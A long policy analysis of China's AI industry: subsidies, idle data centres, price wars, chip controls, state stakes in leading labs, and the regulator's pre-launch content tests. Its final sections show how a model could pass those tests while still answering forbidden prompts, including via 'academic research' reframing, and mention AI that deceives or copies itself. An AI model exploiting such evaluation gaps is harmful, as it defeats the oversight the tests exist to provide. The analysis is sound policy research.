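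*Industrial policy* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2019), an earlier summary of the project, called the support massive and found that most of it went to entry subsidies. The policy sharply raised investment, the number of shipyards and China's share of the world market. It also produced low returns, split the industry among many firms, left capacity idle and pushed down ship prices worldwide. The 2025 study concludes that a government seeking market share could justify production and investment subsidies, but that entry subsidies were wasteful.

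The government later tried to consolidate the industry by directing support to a "white list" of approved yards, but the list did not include the most efficient firms. Officials who want fewer and stronger AI labs may not know which ones to keep either, and the ones they keep may not be the most careful. The Cato Institute's *Industrial Policy Implementation*, a brief by the same economists, says that steel, solar panels and cars show similar patterns.

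Barwick and colleagues also looked for reasons the policy might have made sense despite its poor returns. They found some support for the idea that cheaper ships lowered freight rates and so helped Chinese trade. Cheap AI could similarly help the wider economy. A government that wants AI used throughout the economy may not mind if the labs that supply it earn very little.

### Idle data centres

AI data centres are the closest match to the shipyards. China's local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched more than 500 of them in 2023 and 2024, and up to 80 percent of the new computing power went unused, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*. A Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025) found that government procurement for such centres was worth 24.7 billion yuan in 2024, ten times the figure for 2023. Four people in the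 industry estimated that the centres used only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity. Investors and local governments had expected state bodies to buy the computing power and built without checking who else would want it.

At a conference on urban policy in July 2025, Xi Jinping complained that officials always proposed the same few projects (AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles) and asked whether every province had to develop them. The planning ministry was already reviewing the whole sector and had banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. It also planned to require developers to show a purchase agreement and a minimum rate of use before they could build.

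China has kept building AI computing centres even though much of their capacity is unused. By June 2026 it had more than 500 in operation and nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to 赛格大道 (2026), in *全国500座智算中心*, an article from a Chinese business blog. The article cites figures from a state research academy showing that centres supplied about 3.8 billion chip-hours of AI computing in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion of them, or 36.8 percent. By one count, AI appears in the new five-year plans of 119 of 293 prefecture-level cities. Companies care about the price of a chip-hour, but officials judge a centre by the money invested, the number of racks and its theoretical computing power, so a centre can count as a success for the official who built it even if it has no customers.

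Some AI labs are short of computing power even though many data centres stand idle. Alibaba's chief executive told investors that almost no chips in its cloud servers were idle. *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (Economic Daily, 2026) reports that a leading model company stopped accepting new subscribers because it was close to the limit of its capacity. According to *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (Guo, 2026), centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips have more customers than they can serve, while most of those with lesser brands stand idle because customers would have to adapt their software, which might still run badly. Distance is also an obstacle, since signals from some regions take up to 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, which is too slow for many live services.

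The comparison with shipbuilding fails here because a half-empty shipyard can usually build a ship that somebody wants, while a half-empty data centre in western China may be unable to train or run a leading model at all. Local subsidies have produced plenty of what cities can build, but that doesn't include advanced chips. According to 赛格大道, Chinese factories can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, against demand for more than 4.2 million.

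Some of the idle capacity might still be useful for safety testing. A dangerous-capability evaluation can run overnight, so a delay of 100 milliseconds hardly matters. Graylin and colleagues report that several Chinese chipmakers displayed systems at the 2026 Shanghai conference and described them as ready for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and others. A lab would still have to adapt its software and trust a local government's data centre with the weights of an unreleased model. Trusting the data centre may be harder, since a leak would give away the lab's main product.

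### Token prices and free gifts

Labs charge developers by the token to use their models through an API, which lets other software send them requests. The price war began in May 2024, when DeepSeek offered its V2 model for 1 yuan per million input tokens. Within weeks, ByteDance priced a model below that, Alibaba cut one of its prices by 97 percent, and Baidu made two smaller models free.

Labs raised prices in early 2026 and then cut them again, according to *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (Global Times, 2026). In late May DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75 percent. *The Price of Intelligence* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), adapted from the Chinese outlet LatePost, reports that the phone maker Xiaomi cut some prices by up to 99 percent the same month and that Tencent's cloud service cut its charges for DeepSeek's V4 models by up to 97.5 percent in June.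 In August DeepSeek introduced off-peak prices at half the peak rate, and in September it lowered some prices again with V4.1 Flash.

An industry insider told the Global Times that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of electricity. That may be close to true of its lowest prices, such as 0.025 yuan per million tokens on V4-Pro, but these apply only to input that the system has already processed and stored. DeepSeek's API business as a whole has a high gross margin, reported at 82.9 percent for the first seven months of 2026. This is consistent with what its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors, which was that DeepSeek aimed to earn back the cost of equipment within ten months. If equipment lasts five years, that implies revenue of six times its cost, or a gross margin of about 83 percent.

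That margin leaves out research and salaries, so a lab can earn it and still lose money overall, as some of its listed rivals do. But it is evidence against the simple account in which subsidised firms sell at a loss until nobody can afford a safety test. Some of the price cuts came from better engineering. V4.1 Flash needs a quarter as much high-speed memory as its predecessor to store the text it is processing. Chinese labs also sell different products, unlike the firms in the Cournot model. Moonshot prioritises performance with its very large Kimi K3, which is too expensive to run for anyone to sell it at DeepSeek's prices.

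A price cut alone is weak evidence of overcapacity, since American labs have been cutting prices too. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced cuts of 80 percent for one version of GPT-5.6 and 20 percent for another, and that Anthropic dropped a planned increase. Chinese competition was part of the reason, so Chinese subsidies may have contributed indirectly.

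Spending on new users looks more like involution, because much of it pays people to switch between similar products. Before the Lunar New Year in February 2026, Alibaba announced promotions worth 3 billion yuan for its Qwen app, Tencent 1 billion for its Yuanbao chatbot and Baidu 500 million. Alibaba's campaign let users order food and shop through the app, according to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, spends about $5 million a year, so Alibaba's holiday budget would fund METR for more than 80 years. The big companies can afford safety tests, but they apparently expect more benefit from new users.

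Beijing has been campaigning against involution since the Communist Party's Politburo warned of it in July 2024. The campaign has concentrated on solar panels, electric cars and food delivery. A revised competition law, in force since October 2025, bars online platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost, but it does not apply to a lab that sets a low price for its own model. Even a general ban on selling below cost would be hard to apply to DeepSeek, which charges more for tokens than it spends serving them.

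Officials may not want to stop the price cuts, since cheap tokens help spread AI through the economy. The Global Times, a Party newspaper, presented the 2026 cuts as part of a shift to "high-quality growth", an official term of praise. Beijing seems more open to restraint abroad. Chinese contacts told Graylin and colleagues that the government was willing to press companies to moderate the aggressive export practices that alarm foreign competitors.

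Raising prices by setting a minimum might not make labs more careful. Labs that could no longer compete on price would compete harder to release newer and stronger models. Each day's lead would then be worth more, so labs would gain more by skipping a ten-day test. The extra income would help them pay for the test but wouldn't give them any more reason to run it.

Weak firms have left the model business faster than they left shipbuilding. One sign is that far fewer models were on show at the Shanghai conference in 2026 than in 2025. MERICS lists Baichuan among the best Chinese developers of mid-2023 and says that a model from 01.AI topped an international ranking that November. Neither company is among the nine leading labs of 2026. A shipyard can keep building ships for decades, but a language model is out of date within months, and its owner must then pay for a new one or give up. A company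 that gives up can build products on another developer's open weights, so local officials may not have to admit a failure. Robotics is at an earlier stage. More than 200 robot companies exhibited at the 2026 conference, and participants expected many to disappear or merge within two years.

### Whether chip controls starve safety testing

Chinese developers told Graylin and colleagues that a shortage of chips leads labs to cut corners, and argued that the United States would let China have more computing power if it really cared about safety. The shortage has since worsened. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects to take a year or more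 between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power.

The strength of the labs' argument depends on how much computing power an evaluation needs. Suppose one has 1,000 tasks, the model attempts each task ten times, and each attempt uses a million tokens, half input and half output, for a total of 10 billion. CTB with Zhou Zhou describe a test in which one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips running Kimi K3 handled about 8.1 million tokens an hour, with the same even split. Ten such servers would finish the evaluation in a little over five days. At a rental price of $8.99 per chip-hour, it would cost about $89,000. Repeating it on several versions of the model, including one with its refusals removed, might cost ten times as much.

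The share of training compute is also tiny. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, and running the finished model takes about two. The test's share is therefore

2 × (test tokens) / (6 × (training tokens)).

For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, a 10-billion-token evaluation takes about 0.01 percent as much computation as training. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, so the evaluation's share of chip time could be several times higher, but it would still be well below 1 percent.

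Safety testing costs labs more in staff than in chips. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a full testing programme at a large American lab would cost about $25 million, or a thousandth of a $25 billion training run, and reports hearing from people at labs that staff and added complexity would account for most of the burden. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that the figure holds only if testing is strictly separate from the rest of a lab's work. Labs already spend enormous sums checking and correcting models during development, and nobody can say exactly how much of that is for safety. If a Chinese lab spent $250 million on training, the same $25 million would be a tenth of that amount. This supports the complaint that poorer labs find testing harder to afford, but more chips wouldn't give them more biologists or security specialists.

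A shortage of chips matters more for safeguards that run all the time than for pre-release tests. Suppose a lab uses a second model to check every conversation for signs of an attack, and this takes 5 percent of its computing power. A lab with idle chips gives up very little, but a lab that is turning subscribers away has to refuse about 5 percent more business. Research into better safeguards also competes with training for chips. The labs' argument is therefore fairly good for monitoring and safety research but poor for pre-release tests.

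Critics of the argument also doubt that a lab would use extra chips for safety. The Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* argues that more computing power would mainly strengthen Chinese labs' ability to train and serve models that compete with American ones. The rule about private benefit predicts the same. More chips slightly reduce the direct cost of a test, but they don't create a penalty for skipping it or a customer who insists on it. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* adds that, despite a large overall disadvantage, China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs when these used about 100,000. A lab with anywhere near that many chips can spare 80 of them for five days.

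Slower releases could give labs more time for tests, since ten days is about 5 percent of a six-month cycle and less than 3 percent of a year. But a lab under pressure can release a smaller update in the meantime. Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because American labs had got better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). That same month it released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model. Doing this keeps customers interested, but it adds another release that would need testing.

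### Why no lab slows down alone

On 13 September 2026, after the release of V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published a blog post that was widely read in China. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, and he expected AI to write them as well as he could within six months to a year. He carried on with the work because, as translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." Even if he slacked off or sabotaged the training, he wrote, other companies' models would still develop and end his career in the same way.

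Liu was writing about his job and didn't mention biological weapons or loss of control, so the post isn't evidence that DeepSeek's staff want to slow down for safety. The same reasoning applies to safety, though, since one lab's restraint hardly changes what the others build. Liu also had a reason to want speed. He believed that everyone should have cheap and open access to the strongest AI, and he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. On that view, a delay at DeepSeek also leaves American companies in control for longer.

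Labs could agree to wait for one another, but such an agreement is harder to sustain with more labs. Suppose each lab has a 90 percent chance of keeping a promise to test before release, independently of the others, and the agreement collapses if any lab breaks it. The agreement holds 73 percent of the time with three labs, 59 percent with five, and 39 percent with nine. It therefore becomes more fragile when subsidies bring in more labs and less fragile when labs merge or fail.

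## State shareholders and stock exchange filings

Buying shares gives a government a continuing interest in what a lab does, whereas a subsidy gives it little influence once the lab has spent the money. Shareholders can usually vote and read the accounts, and some negotiate a board seat. A state investor could use any of these rights to ask for a dangerous-capability evaluation before a launch, though a company run by its founder may be free to refuse a small shareholder's request.

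### Where the money comes from

State money reaches labs through national funds, state companies and local "guidance funds", which invest city or provincial money and try to attract private investors. The industry and finance ministries set up the 60-billion-yuan national AI fund in January 2025 with a planned life of 13 years, according to Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026). Officials have never published a list of its investments. Sina used company registers and press reports to identify about 16 of them, with disclosed spending of about 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the fund.

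The CAC, which decides whether a chatbot may launch, also set up the China Internet Investment Fund with the finance ministry in 2017. Sina counts six developers of large models in the fund's portfolio, none of them among the nine leading labs. But in 2021 a company that the fund partly owns bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A tiny stake can therefore carry a good deal of influence if the contract provides for it. A director with ties to the internet regulator would probably watch content more closely than cyber or biological risks.

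*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared the government and private funds that invest in Chinese AI firms. Government funds spread their money more widely across the country and chose firms that looked weaker at the time, but those firms later grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Private investors tended to follow government investors, especially when a firm's hometown government had backed it despite a weak record. Of the AI firms with both kinds of funding, 71 percent got government money first, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*.

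One explanation for the faster growth is that local officials know things about local firms that distant investors can't see. The growth could also come from a low starting point, since a firm with little existing software can easily double its output, or from government contracts that a government shareholder may bring. Stanford SCCEI considers it unclear whether the innovation was worth the money.

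If private investors do follow the government, a local fund that made its early investment in a lab conditional on a safety evaluation could also influence the lab's later investors. This would work better for future start-ups than for today's leading labs. The national AI fund, for example, bought into DeepSeek only after the lab was famous and had plenty of other offers.

### Who owns the labs

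DeepSeek raised no outside money until 2026. In June it closed a round of more than 50 billion yuan, and investors had to put their capital into a limited partnership managed by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to The Business Times' *China's DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026). In a limited partnership, the manager makes the decisions and the other partners mainly share in the gains. Jiang reports in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026) that the deal secured Liang's control.

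Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker, had to disclose to its shareholders that a fund it had invested in had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265 percent stake in DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). The disclosure made the price public and implies that DeepSeek is worth about 351 billion yuan. The national AI fund invested about 980 million yuan in the same round, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026), or about 0.28 percent of the company at that valuation.

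More state money arrived in October, when DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion from investors that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) gives details from the company register. The new investors hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek through another partnership. The state telecoms company China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities, a state-controlled broker, each contributed about 7.7 percent of the money. Each therefore owns roughly

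0.077 × 17.3% ≈ 1.3%

of DeepSeek. The new shares also diluted the national fund's stake to about 0.23 percent, assuming that it bought no more. These three holdings add up to about 3 percent. China Telecom and possibly other state investors hold further shares. So Graylin and colleagues were right to describe DeepSeek as partly state-owned, but the known stakes are small and Liang still runs the company.

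The national AI fund also invested in Moonshot, in a round that valued the lab at $35 billion. Caixin reports only that the fund took part, while Sina reports that it led the round and that the round raised over $3.5 billion. The round's investors therefore bought roughly a tenth of Moonshot between them, so the fund's stake must be smaller.

Zhipu has had state investors for longer. The Edge Singapore lists several local government funds among Zhipu's backers, alongside Alibaba and Tencent, and reports that this support helped it win contracts from state-owned customers. Before Zhipu's Hong Kong listing, its founders and their allies held about 33 percent under an agreement to vote together. The food-delivery company Meituan held 4.27 percent, according to Zhipu's prospectus (ZhipuAI, 2025).

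MiniMax is a Cayman Islands company with weighted voting rights, which give some shares more votes than others. Holders of the shares with more votes can win a vote even if most other shareholders oppose them, so a state fund that bought ordinary shares on the Hong Kong exchange would have little say.

In all four labs, the founders or their allies have far more control than any known state shareholder. The state's power over the labs comes from regulation, contracts and official favour, which it would have without owning shares. A stake can add access to information, if the investor has negotiated it.

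### The cost of a state shareholder abroad

Graylin and colleagues report that firms planning to expand abroad often resist selling shares to central or local governments, because state ownership can become a liability there. A foreign bank or ministry may worry that a state shareholder could obtain its data, or that its own government will later restrict the supplier. On 20 October 2026, Caixin reported that the US Department of Homeland Security had banned civilian federal agencies from using DeepSeek's products. State ownership is at most one reason for such bans, because American officials distrusted DeepSeek long before any state fund bought shares in the company.

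A lab's resistance to state investment should depend on where its customers are. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu earned about 85 percent of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, and only about 12 percent of that revenue came from outside mainland China. State investors who could help Zhipu sell to state companies were worth more to it than the foreign sales they put at risk. MiniMax sells consumer apps such as Talkie and Hailuo AI around the world, so it has more foreign sales to lose by taking state investment.

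A state shareholder could weaken a lab's safety incentives by driving away foreign customers, who are among the few people who might pay for safety. In the earlier hypothetical, these customers accounted for 12 million of the 20 million yuan in benefits from a ten-day test. If a state shareholder drove away half of them, the benefits would fall to 14 million yuan. To make up the difference, the shareholder would have to want the test itself and reward the lab with 6 million yuan for running it.

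### What the labs told investors

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax a day later. Stockopedia notes that both went public unusually early because US-China tensions had reduced venture funding. Their losses had been growing quickly.

| US$ million | Zhipu revenue | Zhipu net loss | MiniMax net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 20 | 74 |
| 2023 | 17 | 109 | 269 |
| 2024 | 43 | 408 | 465 |
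| 2025, part-year | 26 (six months) | 325 (six months) | 512 (nine months) |

Most of Zhipu's loss comes from research spending. In 2024 the lab spent 2.2 billion yuan on research and development, seven times its revenue. Some of the loss involved no cash spending, because Zhipu's early investors had the right to make it buy back their shares, and accounting rules treat that right as a debt that grows with the company's value. In the first half of 2025, growth in this debt accounted for 429 million yuan of the 2.36 billion yuan loss.

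In October 2025, Zhipu had 8.9 billion yuan in cash, short-term investments and bank credit, enough for about 27 months at the 327 million yuan a month it was using up in the first half of the year. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models.

Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax set aside a separate share of its listing proceeds for safety. Zhipu planned to spend about 70 percent on research into general-purpose models, and 10 percent each on its model platform, on partnerships and investments, and on general purposes. MiniMax assigned 20 percent to its apps and 10 percent to general purposes, which leaves about 70 percent for research on foundation models. Either lab could fund safety work from its research budget, but investors have no figure for checking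 how much it spends.

Zhipu also gave investors a summary of twelve major risks, including competition, dependence on other companies' computing power, the loss of key staff, and new AI regulation in China. The summary also includes the risk that Zhipu might fail to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work. It does not include losing control of such a system or the use of a model in a cyber or biological attack. The summary covers only the risks Zhipu considered most important, so it is better evidence of the lab's priorities than of all the risks it knew about.

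Zhipu AI's IPO prospectus presents new compliance burdens as a leading risk. The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations* reports warnings about content censorship, data security and limits on military use. The site is a weak source, but its account agrees with the prospectus. Companies write risk factors largely to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they concentrate on what could reduce profits. If China required testing of frontier models, labs would probably list the requirement as another burden, and they would then have to tell investors if they were likely to fail it.

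### Patient owners and impatient markets

A state owner might make a lab more careful. A fund with a 13-year life doesn't need the lab to release models quickly, and its managers may fear blame for a public disaster more than they value a slightly higher return. Some state funds have been patient. For example, the China Internet Investment Fund invested in the speech company Unisound in 2018 and waited seven years for it to list, according to Sina.

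But state investors who are patient about profits may still want quick launches. Officials also like to count stock market listings, and the same fund has had 36. Zhipu's early investors, who included local government funds, held buy-back rights that lapsed when it listed, so they too had reason to want a growing company that the stock market would accept. State companies also have commercial aims. China Mobile's investment fund buys stakes in firms that strengthen the company's supply chain, and often then develops products with them.

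Managers of public money don't always avoid scandal. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* describes widespread corruption and waste in the state chip funds that preceded the national AI fund, although it argues that China's approach has since changed. Shareholders also have less reason to insist on expensive precautions if they expect the state to rescue the company. Graylin and colleagues write that DeepSeek's valuation rests partly on the expectation that the state will underwrite its long-term success.

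The stock market puts a different pressure on labs, because a lab that pays for research by selling shares needs investors to stay excited about its next model. Zhipu sold its shares for HK$116.20 each in January. In July it offered 19.8 million more at HK$1,588 or above, to raise about US$4 billion for research and other purposes, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026). If a ten-day safety test delayed a launch until after the share sale, and investors then paid 5 percent less, Zhipu would raise about US$200 million less, which is far more than the test would cost.

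A high share price also gives owners more to protect. CAISI put Zhipu's market value at $65 billion in mid-July. Suppose an attack traced to one of its models would halve that value, a loss of $32.5 billion. The test would then be worth a $200 million delay if it lowered the chance of such an attack by

200 / 32,500 ≈ 0.6 percentage points.

A test might well achieve that for a model with serious cyber abilities, but only if investigators could trace an attack to the lab and investors held the lab responsible. Shareholders who plan to sell within months have little reason to care about an attack that might come in two years.

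Hong Kong requires listed companies to report results only twice a year, so the pressure to show growth every quarter is weaker there than in Shanghai, which requires quarterly reports. In June 2026 Zhipu, then formally called Knowledge Atlas Technology in English, proposed to sell shares in Shanghai too. That sale needs approval from China's securities regulator, which gives the state an opportunity to ask about safety without buying any shares.

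The evidence so far fits the growth account a little better. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and began its $4 billion share sale 22 days later. CAISI found that Zhipu had published no results of its own on the model's cyber capabilities or safeguards. One launch is weak evidence, because a lab that releases models every few months will often release one close to a share sale. Unlisted Chinese labs rarely publish safety results either, so the stock market can't be the whole explanation.

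Comparing the same lab before and after its ownership changed would give better evidence. DeepSeek and Moonshot both took money from the national AI fund in 2026. If state owners favour caution, these labs should start to publish more safety results or wait longer to release finished models, compared with similar labs that have no new state investor. If pressure from stock market investors speeds up releases, launches at Zhipu and MiniMax should cluster before share sales and results announcements. The investment contracts would be more direct evidence. A clause giving the national fund access to test results, or a say over the release of a dangerous model, would show that at least one state owner had asked for a role in safety. The known terms of the fund's stakes cover only the price and the number of shares.

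## The content tests a model must pass before launch

The CAC can demand information from a lab without owning shares in it. Before a company can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to send the regulator its own assessment of the model and let officials test it. The officials mostly look for forbidden content. Labs have good reason to work on preventing it, because there is no public sign that any other Chinese authority routinely tests models before release.

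### From application to launch

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the mainland public, including through an API. If the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. In practice, this requirement covers public chatbots and image generators generally, according to Bit Wise in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed several Chinese lawyers about the procedure between April and June 2024.

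The model filing grew out of an older procedure. Since 2022, companies have had to file their recommendation algorithms within ten working days of launching a service. This algorithm filing still exists and is largely a formality. For public generative AI, the CAC added a second, much harder filing for the model itself before the law set out the new steps. The lawyers said the procedure kept changing, so one company's experience could differ from another's three months later.

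A lab sends the second filing to its provincial cyberspace office. It includes a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for workers who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Under the 2024 version of the technical rules, three people had to sign a self-assessment done in-house: the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the safety assessment and the manager responsible for its legal part. One person could sign in two of these roles. Nobody has to sign a statement about whether the model could help with a cyberattack.

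The lab also creates test accounts for the provincial office. Officials, or agencies they hire, use these accounts to question the model. If the answers don't satisfy them, the lab trains the model further and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds. The CAC hasn't published its questions. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to be the main concern, but they disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or just forward the documents to Beijing.

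Scholars have disagreed about whether the filing requirement amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms merely register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators treat filing like licensing because they withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. The repeated rounds of testing support Sheehan's view. A lab can't formally fail, since it can always revise the model and try again, but it can't lawfully launch the model to the public until officials accept the filing.

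According to Qian, a service that deploys an existing model usually waits two to three months, compared with up to five for a newly developed model.

The public learns very little when the wait is over. Provincial offices announce new filings as they come, and the CAC publishes a national list every couple of months. An app must display the name and filing number of the model it uses. The authorities don't publish unsuccessful applications, test results or self-assessments. The older algorithm registry was no more open. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) found that companies uploaded their self-assessments as files the public could not see. A lab that included a good dangerous-capability evaluation in its application would therefore not improve its public reputation unless it published the results itself.

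The process is easier for apps that call a model already on the list. Their developers register with the local cyberspace office, which issues a number to display in the app. The table shows both totals.

| End of | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| March 2025 | 346 | |
| August 2025 | 538 | |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
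| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) accepted 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 it accepted in all of 2025. Cities like to boast about these totals. The early figures come from China Daily, those for December 2025 from MLex, those for February from Digital Policy Alert and those for June from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The latest are in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

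In September and October 2026 the CAC accepted 133 services, or more than two a day. It was already struggling with the workload in 2024, when fewer than 200 had completed the procedure. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was considering reserving the full review for a smaller group of high-risk models. The definition of "high-risk" would matter a good deal, because nobody could thoroughly test 1,245 services, most of which are not frontier models, for biological and cyber dangers, but a regulator could test the few dozen strongest models released each year.

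### The national standard

Labs test their own models against the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it isn't legally binding. But according to its introduction, it supports filing and registration, and a lab that ignored it would have trouble getting its models accepted. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it, along with universities, state research bodies and other companies.

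The standard sorts 31 risks into five groups. A lab must write test questions for every risk, and the minimum number of questions is higher for political content and discrimination.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, health | 50 |
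| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of others' rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to physical or mental health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or infrastructure | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the whole bank must have at least 2,000, and the lab must update it monthly. The lab also needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, updated weekly. The keyword minimums apply only to the first two groups.

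Two smaller question banks test refusals. One has at least 500 questions the model should refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two groups, and the other has at least 500 it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. A lab therefore can't pass by training a model to refuse every question about China. It has to teach the model which questions to answer and what to say.

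The tests draw samples from these banks and from the training data.

| What the lab checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
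| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

These pass marks all come from the standard's predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. Provincial offices often want better results. Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent.

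The written test is weaker than it looks, even on politics, because the pass marks are averages. Suppose a bank of 500 questions that a model should refuse contains 20 on inciting separatism, the minimum allowed. A random sample of 300 would include about 12 of them. A model that answered all 12 and refused everything else would refuse 96 percent of the sample and pass. Officials with a test account would probably notice within minutes, but their testing makes up for gaps in the written test only on the subjects they ask about.

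TC260-003 mentioned frontier risks but required no tests for them. It told providers to pay close attention to long-term dangers, to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the possible use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The May 2024 draft of the national standard dropped this passage, as Bit Wise pointed out, and the final list of 31 risks includes none of these dangers. An official could still object to instructions for making a nerve agent, either as harm to someone's physical health or under the catch-all "other content prohibited by laws".

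Dropping the passage probably changed little in what labs did, because no test depended on it. TC260 has also since covered such dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is separate from the filing tests. But officials asking a lab about malware or self-copying can no longer cite the document it uses for its filing, and the lab's safety staff can no longer cite it to their managers.

### What a sample of 1,000 can miss

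Suppose a model does something severe, such as giving working instructions for a dangerous weapon, once in every 10,000 prompts. The chance that a test of 1,000 prompts shows this at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%.

More than nine times out of ten, the weapon instructions don't appear in the test, and the lab sees nothing wrong. When they do appear, they lower the score by a tenth of a percentage point, the same as a rude remark about people from another province, because the score doesn't account for severity. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass.

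If a behaviour occurs on average once in 10,000 prompts, a lab would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. With NetEase's larger bank of 10,000, the lab would have a 63 percent chance. An attacker who can send 10,000 prompts has the same chance of getting the answer, and a program can send that many cheaply. If the public sends the service ten million prompts a day, the behaviour will occur about a thousand times.

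This calculation favours the test because it assumes that the lab's questions are as likely to trigger the behaviour as real prompts are. The lab writes the questions itself, and the standard doesn't require red-teaming, in which testers try to trick the model. A model may refuse a direct question about a forbidden subject but answer when a user describes the same request as academic research. Attackers also reuse and build on prompts that work, rather than choosing them at random.

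The 90 percent mark makes more sense for its original purpose. It applies to the model's raw answers, before keyword filters and other checks remove some of the bad ones. A few tactless answers in a thousand do limited harm, and the company can correct them after complaints, but a single answer with working weapon instructions may be enough to cause serious harm.

### What stays outside the system

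A company that develops and uses a model without offering it to the mainland public is exempt from the Interim Measures. A lab could therefore use its strongest model internally to write code or run experiments for months without filing anything. This exemption matters most for loss of control, because a model that works inside a lab may have access to the lab's computing systems and to the training of later models.

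Services for foreign users are also outside the system. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch a product abroad while they wait for approval at home, so foreign users would test it before Chinese officials had finished their review. The rules apply to services, not to model weights themselves. A company that downloads an open model and uses it for a public service in China has to complete the procedure, but someone who runs the same weights on a private computer does not.

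The regulator doesn't review most new versions of a model, because labs rarely file again. The standard requires a lab to repeat its in-house assessment after "important" updates and keep the records, but it doesn't define "important". A lab could reasonably treat a large gain in coding ability as unimportant if the model's political answers had not changed.

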